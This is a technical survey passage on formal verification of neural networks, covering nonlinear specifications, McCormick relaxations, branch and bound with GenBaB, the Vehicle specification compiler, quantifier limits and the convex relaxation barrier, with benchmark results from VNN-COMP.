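In VNN-LIB 2.0, users can declare that two networks are equal or isomorphic instead of merging them. Roy and colleagues object to merging partly because it prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies. A merged file still contains both sets of weights, but the solver would have to identify which neurons correspond.

If the two networks are identical, a solver can compute the ranges of the hidden neurons once, over a box that contains both x and x′, and use them for both copies. It can also track the differences between corresponding neurons in the two copies, without the extra terms for differences in weights and biases, which are zero. For the symmetric version of global robustness, swapping x and x′ turns one counterexample into another, so the solver needs to search only half of the pairs.

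If two networks are isomorphic, the solver can pair their neurons, but their weights may not be similar. For example, all 45 ACAS Xu networks have the same structure but apply to different situations. The solver would still have to compare the weights to determine whether tracking is worthwhile.

VeryDiff's increase from 23 to 352 proofs makes the speedup that Roy and colleagues expect from these declarations plausible, but doesn't demonstrate it, because VeryDiff always receives two matching networks and needs no declaration. The VNN-COMP 2026 results on isomorphic_acasxu_2026 don't show a gain either, because the competition compared different tools rather than the same tool with and without the declaration. Teuber and colleagues suggest building difference tracking into general verifiers such as Marabou, which would allow a direct test.

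## Nonlinear properties

All the relational properties above compare values with linear inequalities. Other requirements multiply values together or apply functions such as sine, which linear arithmetic can't express exactly, however many runs a query can refer to.

For example, a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum should never predict that the pendulum gains energy. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where h is the height, ω is the angular velocity, and m, g and l are constants. This condition compares the energy before and after a time step, so it contains the squares of an input and an output. A car closing in on another at speed v needs a gap of at least v²/(2B) to avoid a crash, where B is its maximum deceleration. A limit on the Euclidean length of a vector also needs squares, although a limit on its largest entry does not.

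### Did users lose anything?

Users couldn't express these properties in Planet or Reluplex either, because both tools accepted only linear constraints and piecewise-linear ones such as ReLUs. Moving to linear bound propagation therefore didn't take away the ability to express them.

Some general-purpose solvers could express nonlinear properties. Z3 can in principle decide any formula built from polynomial inequalities over the real numbers. dReal also accepts sines, exponentials and similar functions. It either proves that a formula has no solution or reports that a slightly loosened version has one.

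The SMT language that users gave up was very expressive but practical only for tiny networks. The standard complete method for polynomials can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and encoding a whole network adds variables for every neuron. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) write that methods based on SMT solvers can't scale to the networks they analysed, the largest of which had 270 ReLUs. They also note that earlier safety proofs for continuous-time neural controllers, which used dReal, covered only linear networks with a single layer.

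### Relaxing a product

With linear bound propagation, the user can check a nonlinear property with the same kind of query by adding the nonlinear function to the computation graph, as with the layers appended for Boolean conditions. The verifier then bounds the function's result like any other output, and only needs linear bounds for each new operation. For the pendulum, the extra output would be the energy after the step minus the energy before it, and the property holds if this difference has an upper bound of at most 0.

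For a product xy, these bounds follow from the ranges of the two factors. If x lies between a and b, and y between c and d, then (x − a)(y − c) and (b − x)(d − y) are never negative. Multiplying them out gives two lower bounds:

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

xy ≥ dx + by − bd.

Two upper bounds follow in the same way from (x − a)(d − y) and (b − x)(y − c). These four bounds are called the McCormick bounds.

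Suppose a verifier treats x·x as a product of two factors when finding its minimum for x between −1 and 1. The lower bounds become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, each of which drops to −3 at one end of the interval. Averaging them gives a bound of −1 everywhere, while the true minimum is 0. No other weighting does better, because both lines pass through −1 at x = 0.

The error arises because the bounds have to hold for any two factors in these ranges, including 1 and −1, whose product is −1. A linear function that stays below the product at both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can't be above −1 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

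Splitting at 0 removes the error. In the right half, both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the first lower bound is 0. In the left half, the second lower bound is 0.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) made the weighting between the two lower bounds adjustable, so the verifier can tune it together with the slopes of the ReLU relaxations. Earlier work used the single plane that was best for the product on its own. In the example, that plane gives a bound of −3, and tuning improves it to −1.

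A verifier that recognises x·x as a square can do better still by using a tangent to the curve as the lower bound. The tangent at 0 gives the exact minimum without a split. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users multiply variables but has no squaring operator, so the tool has to detect that the two factors are the same. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey mention in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* that few tools accept nonlinear constraints in a query.

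### Splitting without ever finishing

A single split makes a ReLU linear on each side, but a product stays nonlinear however many times the ranges of its factors are split. Halving both ranges only divides the largest error of the McCormick bounds by four. Repeated splitting can therefore bring the verifier's bound arbitrarily close to the true minimum, but the bound may never equal it.

The expression x·x − (2/3)x + 1/9 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1/3)². If a verifier starts with the interval from −1 to 1 and repeatedly halves it, no split falls exactly at 1/3. With the McCormick bounds, the piece that contains 1/3 always has a slightly negative lower bound, so the proof never finishes. If the property only requires the expression to stay above −0.0001, seven halvings around 1/3 are enough.

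When products are involved, branch and bound is guaranteed to prove a property only if it holds with some margin. This limit doesn't apply to ReLU networks with linear properties. Z3 can prove the exact version of this example, so users who move from a polynomial solver lose that ability, at least on networks small enough for the solver.

### Early work with convex optimisation

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) extended verification to nonlinear properties before the current tools did. Its method replaced both the network and the specification with convex relaxations and passed the result to an optimiser. Unlike linear bound propagation, this method could use curved constraints.

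The experiments covered three kinds of property, each tested on small regions around test inputs. For each region, the verifier attempted a proof, and a gradient-based search looked for a counterexample. The share of regions where both failed is an upper bound on the share where the property holds but the relaxation failed to prove it.

The first property concerned how serious a classifier's mistakes are. Confusing a ship with a truck is less serious than confusing it with a bird, so Qin's team assigned a distance to each pair of classes and required the expected distance from the correct class to be at most 0.23. The expectation uses softmax probabilities, which are exponentials divided by their sum. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by that sum leaves a weighted sum of exponentials, and the method relaxes each exponential separately. For changes of up to 6/255 per pixel value, the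 method left fewer than 0.9% of cases undecided.

In the second task, a network read two handwritten digits and the system added them. The property required the expected error of the sum to be at most 1. Fewer than 1.5% of the cases remained undecided for changes of up to 2/255, compared with about 13% for changes of up to 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that multiplying the two digits' probabilities made the relaxation loose.

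The third task, the pendulum, has quadratic terms, which the method handles by introducing a new variable for every product of two inputs or outputs. It applies the McCormick bounds to each product and adds a semidefinite constraint that links all the products. This constraint also requires the new variable for each square, such as x·x, to be at least the square of the original variable. This would give the exact minimum for x·x without a split, but a semidefinite constraint is harder for the optimiser to handle than a list of linear ones.

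At a radius of 0.02, the relaxation proved the energy property for 70.00% of the test points, while a search over a grid of 239,000 points found no violation for 73.98%. A grid can miss violations between its points, so the property may hold for fewer than 73.98%, and the relaxation may have missed fewer true cases than the gap of four percentage points suggests. At a radius of 0.06, the gap grew to 22 percentage points. The relaxation was about ten times faster than the grid search on a state with only three dimensions, and grid search quickly becomes impractical as dimensions are added.

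### Branching on any function

Branch and bound can close the gaps that relaxations alone leave. But most earlier work on branching dealt with ReLUs, where the only sensible place to split is 0. GenBaB, developed by Shi and colleagues and now part of α,β-CROWN, extends branching to any operation that has linear bounds.

GenBaB first chooses which value in the graph to split. Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the improvement. Splitting a value directly changes only the relaxations of the operations that use it, so GenBaB recomputes those to get a linear bound in terms of that value. It then substitutes the value's linear bounds in terms of the network's input, already computed in the first pass, which lets it skip the layers in between. An older method for ReLUs saved time by dropping the linear terms at this point, which made its estimates less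 accurate.

GenBaB then has to choose where to split the range. The midpoint is often a poor choice for a curve such as a sine. Before verification starts, GenBaB takes many possible ranges and finds the split point for each that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It stores these points in a table and looks up the closest range during verification. Building the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model, and the same table works for every property of that model.

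The effect was largest on networks with sine activations. On one with four layers of 100 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 hard robustness properties without branching. It proved 9 when it used the older way of choosing which neurons to branch on and split them at the midpoint. Most of the further gain came from the new way of choosing neurons, which raised the number to 56. Precomputed split points then raised it to 60.

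In models that also contain ReLUs, branching on ReLUs alone gives most of the gain. The table shows how many properties the verifier proved for four vision transformers, which contain products, divisions and exponentials, and for ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark. The last column gives the number of properties for which an attack found no counterexample.

| Model | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | Branching on all operations | No counterexample found |
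|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| ml4acopf | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Only ml4acopf tests a nonlinear property directly. The transformer and sine experiments test ordinary robustness, whose output condition is linear, but they show that the verifier can handle nonlinear operations. The algorithm treats these operations the same way whether they are in the network or in the property.

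### Power-flow constraints

Grid operators solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each power plant should generate. The ml4acopf networks predict the solution from the demand at each point of the grid, which is much faster than solving the problem.

The benchmark checks four kinds of physical constraint. The power entering each point must equal the power leaving it, no line may carry more than its limit, and each generator's output and each voltage must stay within its range. The flow along a line depends on the product of the voltages at its ends and on the sine and cosine of the difference between their phase angles. VNN-LIB has no sine or cosine, so the network file computes the violations and the query compares them with a tolerance.

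These networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters and between 22 and 402 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition α,β-CROWN proved 58 of the 69 properties and refuted 5. PyRAT proved 36 and refuted 3, and NNV proved 17. SobolBox classified 54 as holding, but its answers aren't proofs. No entrant passed the whole problem to a solver such as dReal, so the competition doesn't provide a direct comparison with that approach.

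The high success rate is stronger evidence about the verifiers than about the networks, because the benchmark's designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the tolerances based on whether a simple attack could easily find a violation. If a grid operator needs a stricter tolerance, many of the properties might be false.

### Lyapunov stability

A common way to prove that a controlled system is stable is to find a Lyapunov function, a function of the system's state that is 0 at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step as the system moves. If these conditions hold within a region that the system can't leave, the state approaches the target. For example, a drone that satisfies them returns to hovering after a disturbance.

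To check the condition, a verifier has to bound V(next state) − V(current state) over a whole region. The next state depends on the neural controller and on the laws of motion, which usually contain products and trigonometric functions. All of this goes into one graph, including V, which may itself be a trained network.

The original LSNC benchmark, one of those used to test Clip-and-Verify, has such general nonlinear dynamics, and α,β-CROWN can prove properties of this kind.

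In LSNC-ReLU, the version in the 2025 competition, ReLUs are the only nonlinear operations, because its designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the motion of a drone in two dimensions. The state has six variables, and the drone's controller and V are also trained. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. No other tool has results for this benchmark.

Each property covers only a ring of states around the target, not the target itself. This is necessary in practice because V doesn't fall at the target and falls only very slightly near it, so any error in the linear bounds would prevent a proof there, as in the example with (x − 1/3)². A complete stability argument therefore needs another way to handle the states closest to the target. The proofs also apply only to the approximated drone.

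On the safety certificates of the cersyve benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. NeuralSAT proved four and PyRAT proved two, and each refuted six.

### Reducing polynomials to linear queries

Teuber and colleagues instead leave the linear verifier unchanged. To prove that a neural controller stays safe forever, they start from a set of control rules already proved safe.

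In the cruise-control example, the rules always allow full braking and allow any other acceleration only under conditions that keep the car safe. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical systems, shows that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The remaining task is to prove that the network follows the rules in every state covered by that proof. This property concerns a single run of the network, but it contains polynomials such as v²/(2B), and its "ands" and "ors" can be deeply nested.

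Their method for such properties, Mosaic, has four steps:

1. It adds linear conditions that approximate each polynomial condition from both sides and keeps the original condition in the formula. For example, if v is between 0 and 100, a gap of 50²/(2B) is certainly enough when v is at most 50, and a gap of 100²/(2B) is enough when v is higher.
2. It divides the input space into regions that don't overlap. Each region has a list of linear conditions on the inputs and an "or" of unsafe output sets, which together form a query that a linear verifier can handle.
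3. It uses the star-set verifier nnenum to find every part of each region where the network could produce an unsafe output. Each of these parts is a polytope on which the network is a single linear function.
4. It asks Z3 whether any input in the polytope breaks the original polynomial conditions, and discards the polytope if none does.

The last step is practical because the formula no longer contains the network's neurons. Z3 only has to handle the inputs, and controllers usually have few. The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of ReLUs, but it is doubly exponential only in the number of inputs.

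The second step avoids much of the expansion into disjunctive normal form. A full expansion can repeat the same input region for each unsafe set paired with it, and the verifier would have to analyse the network there each time. In a study of aircraft collision avoidance, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while rewriting the formula as DNNV does could have produced up to 39 trillion.

Teuber's team prove that the method is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks and polynomial conditions, as long as all inputs and outputs have finite ranges. The method could therefore prove properties that hold with no margin, such as the one with (x − 1/3)², which repeated halving can't prove.

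The collision-avoidance study used networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with a separate 270-ReLU network for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, the method proved two of the eight networks safe, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", in 21 and 17 minutes respectively. The "do not climb" proof needed Z3 because the linear approximation alone left false counterexamples.

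The other six networks were unsafe. For example, after an instruction to climb, one of them could tell the pilot to descend and cause a near-collision six seconds later. Each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions, and listing them all took about four to five and a half hours per network. The two proofs don't cover "clear of conflict" advisories or intruders that are climbing or descending, and a partial check of such intruders found counterexamples for both networks.

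Mosaic can replace nnenum with any complete verifier for linear queries by finding one counterexample, excluding the polytope around it and searching again. α,β-CROWN would be harder to use in this way because it accepts only boxes as input regions. The property would have to include the linear conditions that define each region and every polytope that the search excludes. For the unsafe networks, that could add thousands of nested conditions to a single query.

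## Quantifiers and variables outside the network

Unlike SMT-LIB, VNN-LIB 2.0 allows only network variables and has no quantifiers. A user therefore can't state a limit in metres if the network's input is rescaled, or ask whether every state has a safe action. Users can usually get around the restriction on variables by rewriting the query, but the lack of quantifiers is harder to work around because they have to supply part of the answer themselves.

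### The embedding gap

Networks learn best from inputs on similar scales, so engineers usually rescale measurements before the network reads them. Engineers describe safe behaviour in metres, radians or categories, but a verifier works with the network's own inputs and outputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the "embedding gap".

In a newer version of the crosswind example, the network reads (r + 4)/8 instead of a sensor reading r in metres. The requirement is still that

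−1.25 < y + 2·(current reading) − (previous reading) < 1.25

for readings between −3.25 and 3.25. If x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled readings, the readings in metres are 8x₀ − 4 and 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these gives

2.75 < y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The same constants appear in the two Marabou queries that Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, shows for this example. It is hard to tell from them whether the car stays on the road, and a different scaling would change almost every number.

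CAISAR builds the conversion into the network, which slowed several verifiers down. Vehicle, a specification language with its own compiler, leaves the network unchanged and rewrites the query. Vehicle's tutorial uses ACAS Xu property 3, which covers an intruder directly ahead. The user defines a function that subtracts 19,791.091 from the distance and divides the result by 60,261, then states the property with its original limits of 1,500 and 1,800. In the network's units, these limits are about −0.3035 and −0.2986.

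Vehicle also converts counterexamples back. For one network, it reported an intruder at a distance of 1,799.99 with a heading of 3.099997 radians. The property requires a heading of at least 3.10, so this counterexample lies just outside the input region, presumably because of rounding. The tutorial labels the distance as metres, although the original property uses feet. The compiler can't catch the mistake because the labels are only comments.

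Categorical inputs are harder to handle than measurements. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but 20 such inputs have about a million combinations. Most users therefore allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for the range also covers 0 and 1, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to a valid input.

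### How Vehicle removes the user's variables

*Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes the compiler's algorithm. In one of its examples, the user's variables are a₀ and a₁, and the network f receives a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁. Suppose the property is that the output is positive whenever a₀ and a₁ are both between 0 and 1.

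The compiler first negates the property and pushes the negation inward until it reaches the comparisons. The example becomes a search for a counterexample:

there are a₀ and a₁ between 0 and 1 for which f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) ≤ 0.

Next, the compiler replaces each use of a network with fresh variables. Here it introduces x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and y for the output, and records the equations

x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁.

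If a specification feeds one network's output into another, each network gets its own variables and an equation links them.

The compiler then solves the equations for the user's variables, which gives a₀ = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and a₁ = (x₀ − x₁)/2. After it substitutes these into the limits on a₀ and a₁, only network variables remain. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after the version line, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
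  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (and (>= (+ X[0] X[1]) 0.0) (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 2.0)))
(assert (and (>= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.0) (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 2.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

If the network's input x is the user's image a plus a fixed image c, the compiler solves x = a + c once for the whole array, because solving a separate equation for every pixel would take too long. It splits the array into smaller parts only when it can't solve the equation for the whole.

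A specification such as "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" uses the network twice, so the compiler initially creates two sets of variables for it. Once the user's variables have been eliminated, the compiler looks for uses of the same network whose inputs must be equal and merges them. It can't reliably do this earlier, because f(u) and f(v) look different even if another part of the specification requires u = v. Without merging, the verifier would have to handle an unnecessary second copy of the network.

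Vehicle turns a property into a tree of queries joined by "and" or "or". Suppose a property requires every output to be at least 0.5 and some output to be at least 0.75. Vehicle produces one query for each requirement. The property holds if the verifier finds no output below 0.5 and finds an output that is at least 0.75.

Daggitt and colleagues argue that each step preserves the meaning of the specification, but they leave a formal proof based on VNN-LIB 2.0's semantics to future work.

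### Compile time

Vehicle compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds on a laptop processor, not counting type checking. Direct expansion also gives 42. Properties 1 to 4 need one each, properties 5, 9 and 10 need four each, property 6 needs eight and property 7 needs two, for a total of 26. The other 16 are the combinations for property 8, although three would be enough. The compiler therefore probably doesn't remove redundant combinations, which leaves the verifier with 13 more queries than necessary.

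Daggitt and colleagues also compiled robustness and monotonicity properties for networks with 100 to 6,000 inputs. Compile time grew linearly with the number of inputs, which is the best possible growth rate because the number of assertions also grows linearly. When they forced the compiler to treat every array element separately, compiling robustness properties became impractical even for fairly small networks.

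Compilation is still slow in the worst case. If the compiler has to solve for each element of a vector individually, compile time grows at least with the square of the vector's length. An "or" in the specification can also produce exponentially many queries, though solving them would then take much longer than compiling them.

### When a box stops being a box

Rewriting the query can make it harder for verifiers based on linear bounds. In the example, a₀ and a₁ range over a square. The same region in terms of x₀ and x₁ is a diamond with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), which fills half of the smallest box around it. As with the earlier triangular region, α,β-CROWN would have to use that box and move the diamond's inequalities into the safe condition.

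Adding a linear layer in front of the network avoids this. The layer computes a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁, so the verifier can use the original square as its input region, and the extra layer needs no relaxation. However, the verified file is then no longer the deployed one.

The choice matters less for ordinary rescaling. The car example and ACAS Xu both rescale each input separately, which turns one box into another, so rewriting the query leaves the network unchanged and the input region a box.

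### Specifications the compiler rejects

The compiler can fail because it can't solve for a user variable. For example, it rejects "f(a³) ≥ 0 for every a" because x = a³ isn't a linear equation. Every real number is the cube of some real number, so the property is equivalent to f(x) ≥ 0 for every x, but the compiler doesn't make this simplification. If a has a finite range, a verifier based on linear bounds could check the property with the cube included in the computation graph, so the limitation comes from the translation into a query about x.

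A specification can also have more unknowns than equations. If the network's input is x = a + b, the compiler can replace a with x − b, but no equation is left for b. Suppose a and b are both between 0 and 1. Then b must be at least 0 and at least x − 1, and at most 1 and at most x. A suitable b exists exactly when each lower limit is no larger than each upper limit, which gives 0 ≤ x ≤ 2. This method is called Fourier–Motzkin elimination, and Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle uses it alongside Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations. The published algorithm leaves the choice of equation solver open, and stops with an error if the solver finds no equation for a remaining unknown.

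Vehicle also rejects alternating quantifiers, where a "for all" contains a "there exists" or the reverse. Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page of its manual, gives the example

for every y, there is an x with f(x) = y,

which says that the network can produce every possible output. Rephrasing doesn't help. "For every y, it is not true that f(x) ≠ y for every x" uses only "for every", but it means the same thing. In long specifications, an alternation can be hard to spot, so Vehicle uses its type checker to explain where it comes from.

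The restriction applies only to verification. According to Vehicle's *Quantifiers*, users can still train a network towards such a property or export the property to a theorem prover. Neither step proves that the network satisfies the property.

### What SMT solvers allowed

In SMT-LIB, the user can simply declare the extra variables and link them to the network's inputs:

```
(declare-const a0 Real)
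(declare-const a1 Real)
(assert (= x0 (+ a0 a1)))
(assert (= x1 (- a0 a1)))
```

The solver treats variables outside the network like any other variables, so nobody has to solve the equations first. Reluplex and Marabou could also handle these extra variables internally, but Marabou's text format had no names for them.

Linear real arithmetic also has a version with quantifiers, and a computer can in principle decide every formula in it. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) bases a specification language for networks on this logic, and uses automata that read infinite strings representing real numbers to show that the logic is decidable.

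Another method is quantifier elimination, which removes variables one at a time, as with b above. It handles "for all" as well as "there exists", because a condition holds for all values exactly when there exists no value that violates it. But removing a variable with 50 lower and 50 upper bounds produces 2,500 inequalities, and each switch between the two quantifiers requires negating the result and splitting it into cases again. The network's ReLUs add more cases.

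Alternation also makes the problem harder in theory. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), the pattern of quantifiers determines a problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many alternations they need. Ordinary verification queries are on the first level. Given the states of the neurons and the constraint that fails, a single linear program is enough to check a counterexample. A counterexample to "every state has a safe action" is a state where every action fails, and checking that every action fails is itself a full verification problem.

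Users of Planet, Reluplex and Marabou could never express this kind of property, because these tools worked on formulas without quantifiers. The general-purpose solvers that allowed quantifiers could handle only tiny networks, even when the formulas had no quantifiers. In practice, users therefore lost very little ability to prove such properties in the move to linear bound propagation.

### Proving that a safe action exists

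A network might predict a vehicle's next position from its state s and an action a. In a simple case, it computes f(s, a) = s + a, with s and a between −1 and 1, and a position is safe if it is between −0.1 and 0.1. Every state then has a safe action, a = −s.

A direct query for a state s and an action a with an unsafe result returns s = 0 and a = 1. This shows only that some action is unsafe in some state. If the query had no solution, every action would be safe in every state, which is far more than the user needs.

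The user can instead supply a function π that picks an action for each state, and ask the verifier to prove that f(s, π(s)) is safe for every s, which has only one quantifier. With π(s) = −s, the result is always 0, so the proof succeeds and the original property follows. With π(s) = 0, the verifier finds a counterexample at s = 1, but this doesn't refute the original property, because a = −1 would be safe there. To refute it, the user has to choose one state and have the verifier prove that every action is unsafe in it. In both cases, the function or state has to come from outside the verifier.

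A finite list of actions can also work. In the example, the ten actions −0.9, −0.7, …, 0.9 are enough because each is safe for a range of states 0.2 wide, and the ranges together cover every state. The statement "some action on the list is safe" is an ordinary "or", and Daggitt and colleagues explain that their compiler expands quantifiers over finite sets in this way. A verifier based on linear bounds can then split the states into boxes and use a different action in each.

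However, the list can become very long. If the safe range were ten times narrower, the list would need 100 actions, and each action requires another run of the network. If an action has several components, the list has to contain combinations of their values. No finite list works if the vehicle has to reach position 0 exactly, although π(s) = −s still works.

### Letting the controller choose

In many control problems, the network being verified already chooses the action. The verifier then checks whether this controller keeps the system safe, which requires no "there exists" quantifier. The safety certificates in the cersyve benchmark avoid quantifier alternation this way, because each model includes the control policy.

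In the crosswind example, the proof must show that the car stays within 3 metres of the centre of the road when the wind speed changes by at most 1 at each step and each sensor reading is off by at most 0.25. Let p be the car's current position and p′ its previous one. If neither the steering nor the wind changed, the car would move as far as it did in the last step, to 2p − p′. Its actual next position is 2p − p′ plus the controller's output y and the change in the wind.

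The sensor errors can change 2p − p′ by at most 0.75. The controller keeps y + 2·(current reading) − (previous reading) within 1.25 of zero. The car's next position is therefore less than

1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3

metres from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the same argument applies again, for a trip of any length.

Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, one of the theorem provers to which Vehicle can export a property. The verifier had to prove only the condition on the controller. Without a fixed controller, the question would be whether the car can stay on the road at all. Its quantifiers would alternate at every step, since for each change in the wind there would have to be a suitable response.

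The result applies only to this controller and a toy model of the car. Agda also relies on Vehicle's stored result without checking the network proof itself. Daggitt and colleagues are exploring proof certificates that a theorem prover could check.

### Finding weights that work

Repairing a network reverses the order of the quantifiers. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the task as finding weights for which every permitted input gives a permitted output. When the weights are unknown, each layer multiplies them by values that also depend on unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear.

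The user can avoid the alternation by running a loop outside the verifier. A training procedure proposes weights, the verifier searches for a counterexample, and the procedure adjusts the weights to fix it. Each call to the verifier is an ordinary query about a fixed network. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the user has a proof for the final weights. If the loop never reaches that point, suitable weights may still exist.

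## Properties that can be stated but not proved

A repair loop works only if the verifier settles every query, but a verifier can accept a query and never settle it. Sometimes the linear relaxation is too loose to prove a true property, however well the verifier tunes it. Splitting the problem into cases avoids this limit, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Both problems occur even when the specification is a single output row.

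### Relaxing one neuron at a time

In the small classifier, class B's score p + q never exceeds 2, but the linear bounds allow it to reach 3, so without splitting they can't prove that it stays below class A's score of 2.5. Tuning the slopes doesn't help, because slopes change only the lower lines and this bound uses only the upper ones.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that a large class of verifiers shares this limit. The class contains every method that replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over a known range. For a ReLU with input z between ℓ and u and output h, the tightest relaxation of this kind is a triangle:

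h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

CROWN uses one lower line at a time, while the triangle relaxation keeps both. Minimizing an output row over a box of inputs under the triangle constraints is a linear program. No method in the class can get a better bound from the same ranges.

Some verifiers instead use Lagrangian duality, which moves the network's equations into the quantity to minimise, each with its own multiplier. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from a dual method is the same as that of the tightest relaxation, even when the dual method starts from the exact network without relaxing it. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations, among others, and for max pooling over windows that don't overlap.

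"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" reports experiments that used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest bounds that layer-wise convex relaxation allows for image classifiers. The largest perturbation these bounds could certify was only slightly larger than with an existing, much faster method. The smallest perturbation an attack found that fooled the network was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified one. Attacks can miss smaller perturbations, so the verifier may not be responsible for the whole gap. But a comparison of error rates also showed a large gap between the verifier and an exact solver.

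The theorem takes the range of each neuron as given, so it doesn't limit methods that find narrower ranges, as INVPROP does with output constraints. It also applies only to a single input region, so a verifier can avoid its limit by splitting the region or the neurons.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is weaker still, because it keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the small classifier, p and q both lie between 0 and 2, so the upper limit for class B's score is 4. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs. It also relaxes one neuron at a time, with horizontal lines as bounds, so its bounds are never tighter than the triangle's.

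Splitting the input box makes intervals more accurate. Agate, which combines splitting with intervals, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT proved all 139.

### Relaxing inputs or neurons together

The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter single-neuron relaxation, which treats each neuron as a function of all its inputs. In the small classifier, p is max(0, x₁ + x₂) and x₁ is at most 1, so p ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, q ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives p + q ≤ 2, which proves without any splits that class A beats class B. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method based on this kind of relaxation outperformed the best possible method within the barrier.

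Multi-neuron relaxations go further by computing the convex hull of the inputs and outputs of several neurons in the same layer (*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, 2023). They can therefore include constraints such as p + q ≤ 2 directly.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks, even if they capture all the neurons in each layer as tightly as possible. In the earlier network with outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for example, the relaxation of any further layer would have to include the impossible output (0.5, 0.5). Relaxing any fixed number of layers together doesn't remove this limit, which also applies to sigmoid and tanh networks.

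The same paper proves that rewriting the network can make exact bounds possible. Every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a ReLU network that some layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. No single-neuron relaxation, including interval arithmetic, can do this for every such function.

For example, the maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. Passing y through a second neuron, ReLU(y), leaves the function unchanged. The triangle relaxation still gives 1.5, but a multi-neuron relaxation can now include the constraint ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) ≤ 1, which gives the exact maximum.

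The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute its relaxation quickly. Rewriting a network can also make verification harder. The Relusplitter benchmark replaces neurons that are always active or always inactive with uncertain ones, without changing the function or the property. For example, if a neuron always has z ≥ 0, ReLU(z) can be replaced with ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1.

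### What splitting costs

Tighter relaxations reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check, but each case takes longer to bound. Multi-neuron relaxations provably need fewer cases than single-neuron ones for a complete proof.

α,β-CROWN also reuses what it learns from finished cases. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a method called BICCOS, which turns subproblems the verifier has already proved into additional linear constraints. Suppose there is no counterexample in which neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive. Let d₁ and d₂ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The constraint

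d₁ + (1 − d₂) ≤ 1

then rules out this combination in every other case. It links two neurons, so it can also get past the single-neuron barrier. NeuralSAT learns from failed cases in a similar way, with the clause learning of SAT solvers.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every query in polynomial time, whether it uses SMT solving, linear bounds or something else.

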